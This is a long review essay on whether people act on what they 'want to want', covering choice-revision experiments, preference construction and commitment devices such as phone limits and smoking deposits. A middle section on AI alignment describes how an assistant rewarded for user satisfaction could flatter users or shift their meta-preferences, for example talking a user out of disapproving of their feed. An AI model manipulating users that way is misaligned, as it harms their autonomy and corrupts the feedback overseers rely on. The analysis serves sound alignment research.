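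Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran their main experiment with 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Subjects first decided, for each of a series of rules, whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Under transitivity, for example, someone who picks A over B and B over C automatically gets A over C. The decision could affect how much money subjects took home, so they had a reason to take it seriously. Six of the rules were standard ones, including independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the polite guest breaks. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each standard rule, to check whether subjects would accept any rule they were shown. Subjects accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time.

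The subjects then chose between gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to provoke violations. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had declined it, a difference that was not statistically significant. An observer watching only the choices could not have told who wanted to follow the rules. This supports asking people which rules they want to follow, though it also shows that sincerely accepting a rule may have little effect on what they do.

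In the last stage, subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was:

| Response to a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% |
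| Other changes | 3% | 11% |

When subjects resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule, they sided with the rule about four times out of five. But if higher-order preferences always won, hardly anybody would have given up a rule after seeing what it required. Although some subjects may have misunderstood a rule at first, the results still fit Armstrong's weighted model better than his earlier one, because people sometimes put their choices ahead of their principles.

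The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. Tiredness may explain some of them. In a version where subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Some people may also like a rule in general and not mind breaking it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested one complicated rule, independence, on 500 people online. Participants changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with the rule and in 31% of conflicts with its opposite. Those with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices about twice as often as they gave up the rule, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against reading much into this correlation. Still, if people revised their choices mainly because they had thought carefully, we might have expected the opposite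 pattern.

### Replications and redesigns

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data, examining each rule separately and adjusting for the fact that some subjects had contributed many conflicts and others few. They confirmed that people prefer the standard rules to their opposites. But people were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The data on some of the other four are too thin to show much. For example, only 5% of subjects had accepted the opposite of the consistency rule, which left seven conflicts for comparison.

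Bayle and colleagues also ran a preregistered online experiment on independence of irrelevant alternatives, with 451 participants. People who had accepted and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect is real but much smaller than in the original laboratory study. The acceptance rates are more troubling. 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both, although the two rules require contradictory choices. A machine that took these people's stated meta-preferences at face value would immediately run into the kind of conflict that Armstrong's ordering is supposed to prevent.

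In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, presenting mathematically identical choices in different ways. They didn't ask the students to accept any rules in advance. In one pair of questions, 26% of the students who took part in both sessions answered inconsistently. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing each time or different things. The student could then change one answer, both or neither.

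Of the 596 students, 237 came back for a second session two to four weeks later. Their inconsistencies between different presentations fell from 22.4% of possible cases at the start to 8.4% at the end. Cycles of preference, like the earlier one between scrolling, reading and walking, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Students might have changed their answers just because the experimenters asked, so Benjamin and colleagues also gave them chances to revise answers that were already consistent. Students revised these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46% for inconsistent answers. They therefore weren't changing answers at random, though they may still have guessed that the experimenters wanted consistency. Reconsideration also didn't make them systematically more or less cautious about risk, which we might have expected if the procedure had pushed them towards a particular kind of investment.

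One type of inconsistency didn't decline. It involved comparing an outcome with what might have happened instead, and people may have good reasons to care about that. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, designed an experiment around such reasons. One of their choices, which they adapted from a 1992 study, looks like this:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
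|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the standard rule of stochastic dominance requires us to choose the first. But anyone who does so has a 20% chance of winning nothing and knowing that they could have had €30. In the 1992 study, which used prizes a third as large, in pounds, 42% of subjects chose the second gamble. Like the polite guest, they may have cared about something the rule ignores.

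Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the standard rules look better by presenting them beside their absurd opposites, so they left the opposites out. They let subjects revise everything, including choices that broke no rule, and counted people who had initially declined a rule. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changing their choices to fit it, and intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it. Roughly 70% of the violations that clearly fit one of these categories were intentional. Acceptance also varied much more across rules than in the earlier experiment, from about 40% to over 80%.

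These results conflict less than they seem to. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had accepted a rule, and found that they often wanted to obey it. Herweg and colleagues included people who had never accepted the rule, and someone who breaks a rule they reject has no conflict to resolve. Both findings are useful for designing a machine that follows each person's own meta-preferences. Many people will correct their choices to follow rules they accept, but those rules differ from person to person, so the designer can't assume that everyone wants to be consistent in the way economists recommend.

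The experiments also leave open whether the revised choice is the better guide to what someone wants. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) offers a theory of revised choices that doesn't assume they correct errors. It compares what a person normally chooses with what they choose after a prompt that emphasises one of two considerations, such as the long run rather than the present. The person may ignore the prompt, so neither consideration has lexical priority. But if they switch, it must be to an option that is better on the emphasised consideration.

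Suppose the scroller can spend the evening on the feed, split it between the feed and a book, or only read. More reading is less fun tonight but better in the long run. On Ertemel's theory, increasingly strong prompts to think about the long run could move the scroller from the feed to the split evening and then to the book, but never back. If a stronger prompt sent them back to the feed, it must have changed something besides the emphasis on the long run. They might have resented being pushed, for instance, which would tell us little about how they want to spend the evening.

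## The view that asking creates the preference it reports

Suppose a researcher asks the scroller, "Do you wish you enjoyed the feed less?" The scroller has never considered it. They remember how late they went to bed last night, then an article about attention spans, and say yes. On this view, the scroller formed the wish only because they were asked. If the researcher had asked on a day when a friend had posted good news, the scroller might have said no.

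Psychologists have a lot of evidence that people often form a preference when they need one instead of recalling it from memory, as Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) argues. The best-known evidence concerns pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a poor chance of a large one. Many people choose the gamble with the likely small prize but put a higher price on the other. Someone consulting a single stored ranking would put the higher price on the gamble they chose.

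Kanwal and Tran (2026) review related findings in *Constructive Alignment*. People view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the probabilities are identical. Choosing also often leads people to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference intervenes in how it forms.

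Second-order desires are probably more susceptible to these effects than first-order ones. The scroller decides what to do with the phone every evening and learns what each choice is like. They rarely have to decide whether they want to enjoy scrolling, so their attitude about that is likely to be weak. Asking whether they wish they enjoyed it less also suggests that the enjoyment is a problem, since people are rarely asked this about harmless pleasures such as breakfast. If they say yes, they may hold on to the wish partly because they have stated it.

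### No rational agent inside

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued against the reply that people have true preferences and that wording and mood merely distort their reports. They criticised behavioural economists for treating a person as a rational inner agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychology that introduces errors. These economists try to remove the errors and recover what the inner agent wants, but psychology gives us no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

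Their criticism applies to the scroller. Even a scroller who knows exactly how long they spend on the feed, forgets nothing and never reasons badly may find the feed delightful when the phone is in their hand and pointless when they are out for a walk. Neither reaction is a mistake in reasoning, so we can't tell which one shows what they want by removing mistakes.

This is part of Sugden's case for giving people opportunities instead. A scroller who can easily switch between a short feed and an endless one has more opportunity than one using an app whose designers have concluded that the scroller "really" wants an hour. Offering that choice doesn't require knowing what the scroller wants on reflection, or assuming that there is an answer.

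### Whether a constructed answer is still evidence

These arguments count against the idea that people have a hidden preference they can look up. They are weaker against the idea of a reflective preference, because informed and unpressured thought also constructs preferences. A quick answer can be evidence of what someone would want after longer thought, even if it doesn't report a preference that already exists. If we ask a cook whether a soup she has never made would be better with lemon, she forms an opinion on the spot, but that opinion is still a good guide to what she would think after tasting the soup.

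Nor does sensitivity to wording make an answer worthless. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a population in which half the people would want less of the feed on reflection and half would be content:

| Answer | Would want less | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to "Do you wish you enjoyed the feed less?" | 80% | 60% |
| No to "Are you happy with how much you enjoy the feed?" | 50% | 20% |

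The first wording makes 70% of people sound dissatisfied, and the second only 35%. But under both wordings, people who would want less are more likely to sound dissatisfied than people who wouldn't, by a factor of 1.3 for the first and 2.5 for the second. As before, a dissatisfied answer would be no evidence only if both groups were equally likely to give it. Experiments on framing show that wording changes people's answers, not that the two groups are equally likely to give a particular answer.

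A constructed answer can be constructed well or badly. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She comes to want to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself working as a lawyer and she thinks about the question. Brown accepts that the conversation in a sense constructed this desire, but argues that the lawyer still needs to know which surroundings suit her and what kind of challenge she enjoys, or she could construct a desire for a life she would hate. This argument assumes that our second-order desires should help us flourish as the particular people we are. If we accept that, the lawyer's new desire is better evidence the more she knew about herself when she formed it.

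Which part of the answer the question changes also matters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests modelling decisions in three stages: people evaluate the options by several separate standards, weigh those evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide what to do. The scroller might consistently judge that the feed is fun, keeps them in touch with friends and makes them lose sleep, but give sleep a different weight depending on the question. In that case, "I wish I enjoyed it less" is good evidence that they see something wrong with the feed, but poor evidence of how much it matters to them.

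Sometimes people can't weigh their evaluations against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a comfortable country without political freedom. If the scroller still couldn't rank one hour against two after thinking about the feed for a month, the sceptics are right about that scroller. A question could push them into a preference, but it wouldn't be evidence of a reflective preference, because they have none. The earlier comparison between wanting one hour on reflection and wanting two left this possibility out. A researcher could look for it by asking in different ways on different days. People who would settle on an answer should contradict themselves less, though some will be consistent only because they remember what they said last time.

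### A machine that asks and acts

A researcher gains nothing by changing the scroller's mind. But if a machine acts on the scroller's answers and its objective is to satisfy the scroller, changing the scroller's mind may make that objective much easier to meet.

The standard assistance game can't represent this, because the reward parameter θ stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let θ change. Their model includes a transition function,

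T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

which gives the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the machine takes action a. Here θ covers everything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including beliefs and moods. In one of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and she will be more satisfied if it soothes her worries about health than if it keeps encouraging her. She ends up eating badly without guilt, and approves of how the assistant treated her.

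The earlier score, which adds k times a person's approval to the strength of their desire, illustrates the incentive. Suppose the scroller's desire to spend a whole evening on the feed has strength 10, and strong disapproval lowers its score to −5, as in the earlier example. An evening of reading scores 7. The machine can help the scroller read every evening, or it can spend three evenings assuring them that the feed is a perfectly good way to unwind. Those three evenings score 4 each, but afterwards the disapproval is gone and every evening on the feed scores 10.

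| Evenings | Help them read | Talk them out of disapproving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 12 |
| 6 | 42 | 42 |
| 7 | 49 | 52 |
| 30 | 210 | 282 |

A machine that looks more than six evenings ahead will do better by changing the scroller's attitude. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and the machine can irreversibly switch them from one to the other. If the machine can get a higher average reward after the switch than it ever could without it, switching is optimal over a long enough period.

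An instruction to respect meta-preferences doesn't prevent this. The machine has to act on the scroller's disapproval only while it lasts, and once it is gone the machine can recommend the feed without violating the instruction. Giving endorsement more authority may even make the problem worse, because the machine gains from removing the disapproval only if the disapproval counts. With k at 0, the feed would have scored 10 from the start and the machine would have had no reason to change the scroller's mind. Lexical priority creates the same incentive, since one successful conversation can lift an absolute ban.

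Questions are a convenient way to exert this influence because they can look like requests for information, as in "Isn't it nice to switch off after a long day?" Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, warn that a system may treat its own suggestions as proof of what users value. After a long conversation, it is hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from what they accepted at the system's suggestion.

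So far, this is an argument about incentives. Ashton and Franklin say that nobody knows how easily a recommender could change people's meta-preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users in which changes to the feed shifted the emotions they expressed, but a shift in mood is very different from a change in what people want to want. If meta-preferences are as stable as Ashton and Franklin believe, a machine would need more time to change them, which an assistant that someone talks to daily for years would have.

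### Choosing which preferences count

A more carefully chosen objective might remove the incentive. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, partly with a toy example in which a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first theory −100 because he doesn't want to see it, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one 100. A machine that maximizes the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans for three or more steps.

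| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Favours converting Bob |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Can prevent legitimate changes of mind |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
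| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, if the machine leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Those at the present step, ignoring the future | Limits what the machine can do, and still permits clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

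Reflective preferences belong in the "privileged" row. A machine that really aimed at what the scroller would want on reflection would gain nothing by corrupting its own evidence. But designers can't observe reflective preferences, so in training they usually reward something they can observe, such as people's ratings. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished responses, resembles the "final" objective. This training can reward a model for winning people over by flattery or by hiding information.

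Even a machine with the right target may change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. A machine that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he now rates every step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they examined either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. They take some comfort in people's ability to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

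### Safeguards and their gaps

The simplest safeguard is to rely on data from before the machine had any influence. If only last year's answers count, the machine can't raise its score by changing next year's. But the scroller might learn something next year that gives them good reason to change their mind. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a patient called Charlie while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns. Earlier machines may also have influenced the old data. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers first asked him, this safeguard would keep him one. Ashton and Franklin add that some people like how a recommender changes their tastes, and a system that relies on preferences from before those changes can't take that into account.

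Designers could instead ask short hypothetical questions that disturb the person as little as possible, in the spirit of Armstrong's restrictions on what a machine may ask. Brevity helps, but even a short question can have a large effect. Brown imagines a mother asking her son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. She asks because the question might change what he wants. Small effects can also build up. If each question removed just 2% of the scroller's remaining disapproval, fifty questions would leave 36% of it. A machine could avoid disturbing anyone by predicting the answers without asking, but then its conclusions would depend entirely on the accuracy of its predictions.

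Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender able to predict how an item would change a user's preferences should describe the change and ask for the user's consent. They compare this with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. Few recommenders are likely to predict their effects on one person that well. Ashton and Franklin also admit that the recommender could first change the user's meta-preferences and then get genuine consent to the other changes. For example, a scroller who no longer disapproves of the feed would happily agree to more of it.

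Kanwal and Tran would limit conflict between layers of preference, such as immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. Let D be the amount of disagreement between these layers at time t. A policy is acceptable only if

Σ γᵗ D ≤ ε,

where γ reduces the weight of later conflict and ε is the most conflict the designers will tolerate. This would rule out a feed that keeps setting the scroller's cravings against their ideals. Unfortunately, weakening the ideals also reduces the conflict. Suppose D is 1 on every evening that the scroller feels torn, and γ is 1. A machine that helps them cut down while they still crave the feed produces a total of 30 over a month. A machine that talks them out of their disapproval in three evenings produces a total of 3. If ε is 10, only the second machine is acceptable.

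Kanwal and Tran combine this limit with others. One requires that people endorse how things went, but it relies on their final preferences, so the converted scroller meets it. Another forbids the machine to make people's factual beliefs less accurate, but the statement "Plenty of successful people unwind like this" may be true. The best protection is a limit on how far and how fast a person's preferences may move from a baseline, such as how they would have developed with minimal intervention. If this limit covers second-order attitudes, it would rule out the way the machine changed the scroller's mind.

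A limit on distance treats good and bad changes alike. Losing interest in the feed by learning the piano might move the scroller's preferences as far as being flattered out of their ideals would. The formula also compares the average preferences that two policies would produce. On a simple numerical scale, a policy equally likely to make the scroller much fonder of the feed or much less fond of it could leave the average unchanged and count as having no influence. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that minimal intervention is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, and leave open the choice of baseline and the size of every limit.

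### Control and explanation

Brown would give users more control over the system, which is closer to Sugden's idea of opportunity. Current feeds learn mainly from behaviour, such as a twelve-second pause on a video, even if the user only paused because their spouse was talking. Brown suggests that platforms survey their users, let them choose between ranking systems built by other organisations, or let them tell a conversational recommender what they want to see. Users with these controls can change the feed whenever they change their minds, without first discovering a true preference.

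One weakness is that many people ignore the controls they already have, so the default setting still determines what they see. Brown replies that this finding concerns minor options such as "see fewer posts like this", and that people may use better tools more.

A feed can change how people see themselves even when they have control. Brown imagines Farah, a Muslim woman who considers herself progressive but sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because the system chose them based on her neighbourhood. She infers that she must behave like a conservative, and makes more effort to avoid her conservative relatives. Nobody meant to influence her, but she is trying to correct a trait she doesn't have. An explanation of the recommendation would prevent this, but "users like you engaged with this" wouldn't be enough, because she needs to know whether "like you" refers to her behaviour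 or her address. Brown admits that engineers can't yet give clear explanations of the most complex systems.

Too much control could also prevent useful discoveries. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes, which she would probably not have requested. Brown proposes that platforms tell users what patterns they have noticed and ask whether they want more of the same. That might have helped House, but this kind of question also worries Edelman and colleagues, because the system suggests an identity and then records the user's agreement.

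### Asking for reasons instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat preferences as the target at all. A preference is only a ranking of one thing above another, and it doesn't include the reasons and values from which people form it. They want a general-purpose AI system to aim at the ideal of a good assistant, who takes a person's values seriously, admits uncertainty about them and doesn't manipulate them. Such a system would still learn what its user prefers, but it would not count as more successful just because the user became easier to please.

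This removes the incentive in principle. In practice, somebody has to judge whether the assistant behaved well, and a system in training could learn to win over the judges. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want the assistant to let people's values change in acceptable ways, so it needs to distinguish acceptable change from manipulation. They grant that this is hard, and leave society to settle the standards for assistants.

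Edelman and colleagues argue that attempts to repair preferences with meta-preferences or ideal conditions depend on standards from elsewhere, such as a view about what counts as full information. They prefer to record values in a form that includes some structure and justification. Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed one method for doing this, which uses a language model to interview people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. In one study, participants considered how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who was thinking about an abortion. Some began with answers such as telling her to follow the Bible, but after reflection they said they would attend to things like whether she had a chance to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants also judged which values would make someone wiser in a given situation.

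In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought both the process and its results were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the interviews uncovered values people already had. The interviewer was a language model asking people to reflect, so a sceptic can say it helped create the answers. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question.

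An observer can check a person's reasons in a way they can't check a bare preference. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value may improve on an old one if it corrects an error or omission. When the scroller notices that most of the second hour goes on friends abroad, they have found something their original disapproval left out. Hearing many times that everyone needs to unwind adds very little. The two scrollers could give identical answers about what they want to want, but we could often tell them apart by asking why. A machine that understood this test might try to pass it by mentioning the friends every evening and never the lost sleep.

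## Whether people act on what they want to want when they can bind themselves

A scroller who says "I wish I didn't enjoy it so much" but refuses a free lock on the app gives some support to Caplan, who thinks people often express regret because it is convenient. If the scroller instead sets the lock, pays to keep it and still uses it three months later, their behaviour is also evidence of the wish, like the alcoholic's three years of meetings. If they keep acting on the wish after a researcher has stopped asking about it, it is also harder to argue that the researcher's question created it. An observer who treats words and behaviour as fallible evidence can use data on who accepts locks to replace some of the invented numbers in the earlier examples.

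A lock of this kind is a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises their own later choices.

### Choosing what to choose from

If the scroller picks the feed over a book, we learn nothing about which of the two they want to want. Economists therefore study an earlier choice, between sets of options, which they call menus. Write {book, feed} for an evening with the phone in reach and {book} for an evening with the phone locked. People who always did what they had planned, without effort, would have no reason to pay for the lock, because they could ignore the feed. So if the scroller's ranking is

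{book} ≻ {book, feed},

they probably expect the feed to cause trouble. In Gul and Pesendorfer's standard model of temptation, from 2001, they either expect to give in or expect resisting to be unpleasant. A further comparison separates these. A scroller who expects to give in is indifferent between {book, feed} and {feed}, since the evening will go the same way, while one who expects to resist prefers to have the book available.

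A preference for the smaller menu need not be about the scroller's own wants, however, since they may just have an exam on Friday.

Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, tries to isolate the part that does concern preferences. In Ji's opening example, a husband asks his upset wife why she didn't tell him to wash the dishes, and she replies that he should want to wash them. In Ji's theory, a person values a choice partly for its outcome and partly because it reveals that the chooser preferred that outcome to everything else available. The dishes end up equally clean whether he washes them willingly or on request, so if the wife cares about the difference, she has a preference about her husband's preferences.

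An earlier version of the theory, Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, also covers people who judge their own choices. It starts with a person who cares only about the act of choosing and ignores the outcome. The value of choosing x from menu A is then

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)),

where v ranks the options as the person would ideally prefer them, and r(A) is a reference option against which they judge any choice from that menu. Suppose v is 10 for the book and 2 for the feed:

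| Reference option | Choosing the book | Choosing the feed | Having no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| A coin toss between them | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| The feed | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Ji interprets positive values as pride and negative values as guilt or disappointment. People in the top row can feel guilty but never proud, so they are glad to have the choice taken away. People in the bottom row can only feel proud, and they want the phone within reach so that they can take pride in reading instead. Such a person may refuse the lock because they strongly want to prefer books.

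Ji's main assumption is that people can make good or bad choices from any menu. For example, an investor looking for a partner who cares about money should prefer someone who took $10 over nothing to someone who took $20 when they could have had $30. Preferences about preferences can be observed in a similar way, using a game in which one person divides money with a recipient. The recipient first sees how several candidates divided money with others, then picks one of them to play with. The recipient gained nothing from those earlier divisions, so the ranking of candidates reflects what the recipient wants them to prefer.

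Ji defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one had it, and distinguishes this from wanting to have certain desires. A husband who willingly washes dishes but hates doing it could satisfy a wish for the behavior but not a wish for the desire. The theory is therefore closer to Frankfurt's second-order volitions than to the scroller's wish to enjoy the feed less.

### The digital addiction experiment

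Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, gave people the chance to bind themselves and recorded what they did. In spring 2020 they recruited American adults with Android phones, using advertisements that didn't mention phone use. Participants installed an app called Phone Dashboard, which logged the on-screen app every five seconds. The analysis covers 1,933 people and focuses on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants initially averaged 153 minutes a day on these six combined.

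At the start, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. Nearly everyone else said they used them too much and wanted to cut down by 34% on average. These answers are stated first-order preferences about time, like the scroller's "one hour".

The experiment ran in three-week periods and had two treatments, which the researchers assigned independently and at random. A quarter of participants learned that, in a period starting three weeks later, they would earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They used the six apps about 5 minutes a day less while waiting for the bonus period and 56 minutes a day less (39%) during it. In the two periods after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 and then 12 minutes a day less than people who had never had the bonus. Allcott and colleagues infer that using these apps is partly a habit.

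A bonus of $2.50 an hour would also tempt people who are happy with their phone use to cut back, so people's choices between the bonus and a guaranteed sum are more informative. When asked about their reasoning, 24% said they wanted to give themselves an incentive to use the phone less, even if they might earn less.

The other treatment let 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. When time ran out, the app closed. Depending on random assignment, people could then get extra time immediately, after a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. They could also switch off the system permanently, and about 4% did.

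Nobody received money for setting limits, but 89% at some point set one that would have restricted their earlier use. In the last three-week period, which began three weeks after the final survey, 78% still had such a limit. Access to limits reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, and still reduced it by 19 minutes a day in the final week.

The limits people chose would have removed 53 minutes a day from their earlier phone use, but the actual effect was smaller, mainly because they gave themselves extra time. About half of the time saved on the six apps went to other apps on the same phone. Even so, 58% gave up some money to keep the limits for another three weeks, and the average person gave up $4.20.

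Taken together, these results are the hardest to reconcile with Caplan's view, because what people said they wanted predicted what they would do and pay to get it. People who said they wanted to use their phones less set tighter limits and valued those limits more. Both treatments also improved answers to questions about addiction and well-being two to three times as much among people who had shown above-average interest in restricting their use.

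### How the 31% figure works

Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems account for 31% of the time participants spent on the six apps. They define a self-control problem as using an app more than one would have chosen to in advance. In their model, an hour on the apps seems worth more at the moment of choosing than it did beforehand, and they estimate the difference at $1.09. An hourly tax of that amount would reduce use to the level people would have chosen in advance.

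The calculation starts with the first three weeks of the limits, when use fell by 24.3 minutes a day. The model treats all of this as the direct effect of removing temptation. Using the apps less also weakens the habit, which reduces use further. From the way the bonus effect faded, Allcott and colleagues estimate that a fraction ρ = 0.299 of the habit survives from one period to the next, and that each unit of habit adds λ = 1.15 units of use. The long-run reduction is then

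24.3 / (1 − λρ/(1 − ρ)) ≈ 48 minutes a day,

which is 31% of 153 minutes.

Without the habit calculation, the figure would be 16%, about half as large. This calculation is also the weakest part of the estimate. If weaker habits kept reducing use, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and suggest that habits may respond differently to limits than to money, or that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded.

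Some of their other assumptions probably make the figure too low. They assume that the limits removed all temptation, although many people could get extra time. Weighting the sample to resemble American adults also increases the estimate. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideals, and simply offering the tool would probably have had less effect. The figure also varies widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

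Even if the arithmetic is right, it measures how far people depart from what they would have chosen in advance. That is a departure from what they want on reflection only if plans are closer to reflective preferences than choices in the moment are. Ivanov (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency, Commitment, and Welfare in Strategic Settings*, calls this ambiguous for decisions that affect only one person. A plan made at breakfast may overlook something the person cares about, such as friends abroad.

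The sums are also small. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs a person $4.62 over three weeks, close to what participants gave up for the limits, and they stress that people can use social media more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it. Participants wanted to cut down enough to act on it, but most weighed that wish against money and convenience like any other preference. This fits the view that endorsing a preference strengthens it somewhat better than the view that people always act on the preferences they endorse.

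### Smokers' deposits and cigarette taxes

Smoking offers a harder test because the commitment can cost much more. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) studied CARES, a savings account that a bank in the Philippines offered to smokers. Customers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back, and if they failed, it went to charity.

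Only 11% of the smokers accepted the offer. Those who received it, whether or not they accepted, were 3 percentage points more likely than a control group to pass the test after six months. If the offer affected only the people who accepted, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points (3 divided by 0.11). The difference persisted in surprise tests after a year, when nobody had money at stake.

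According to J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, 66% of the smokers who signed up for the savings commitment failed to quit. They had risked their own money, which suggests that they did want to quit. A sincere wish can therefore lead someone to choose a commitment that leaves them worse off. In *When Commitment Fails*, John argues that people often pick the wrong contract because they don't fully understand their own inconsistency. J-PAL also reports that deposit collectors frequently visited some customers, so we can't tell how much of the program's effect came from the money at stake.

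The same project offered other smokers free cards to help them manage cravings. Over 99% accepted, but a year later fewer than half remembered the cards and could say where they were, and about 5% said they still used them. Accepting free help is very weak evidence of wanting to change.

*Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2002) compares cigarette taxes with surveys of happiness in the United States and Canada. If smokers simply prefer smoking at the going price, a higher tax should make them worse off. If they want to quit but can't stick to it, the tax might help, much as a commitment device would, even though they didn't choose it. A fall in smoking is compatible with both explanations, as Gruber notes in the published version, so the researchers needed evidence about well-being.

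They estimated who was likely to smoke and checked whether taxes affected those people's happiness differently from everyone else's, because a direct comparison of places with high and low taxes would also reflect other differences between those places. In both countries, higher taxes made likely smokers happier.

This is evidence against the idea that smokers' regret is only talk, but it is less direct than the evidence from the deposits. The smokers didn't choose the tax, and they could feel happier under it without approving of it on reflection. The group of likely smokers also includes people who don't smoke, and an average gain could hide losses among those who kept smoking and paid more.

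### When demand for commitment is a mistake

People also accept commitments they have no use for. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts that rewarded going to the gym more often and others that rewarded going less often. According to Suchy and Toussaert's *How Robust is Commitment Demand?* (2024), about half of those who took up a contract to go more also took up one to go less, though hardly anyone can have wanted both.

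Whether people accept a lock is a crude measure of demand, so small errors in judging its value can make demand look high. Suppose a lock is worth −$1 to everyone, but people misjudge its value by up to $3 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. A third of them will overestimate it by more than $1 and accept, although the lock helps none of them. Treating their acceptance as proof that they wish to change would be a mistake in every case.

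Allcott and colleagues reply that the gym study measured a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, whereas their participants set limits repeatedly and kept them for weeks. They also found strong correlations between limits and other signs of a self-control problem, which Carrera and colleagues didn't find. This is a good reply, because random error wouldn't lead people who want to cut down to set tighter limits than others.

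But not every limit is evidence that someone wanted to use their phone less. If 42% of participants thought they used their phones the right amount and 89% of those offered limits set a binding one, at least 31% must have set one without wanting less phone use overall. Some may have wanted less Facebook and more of something else. Others may have set a limit because they were encouraged to in the survey, then never bothered to remove it.

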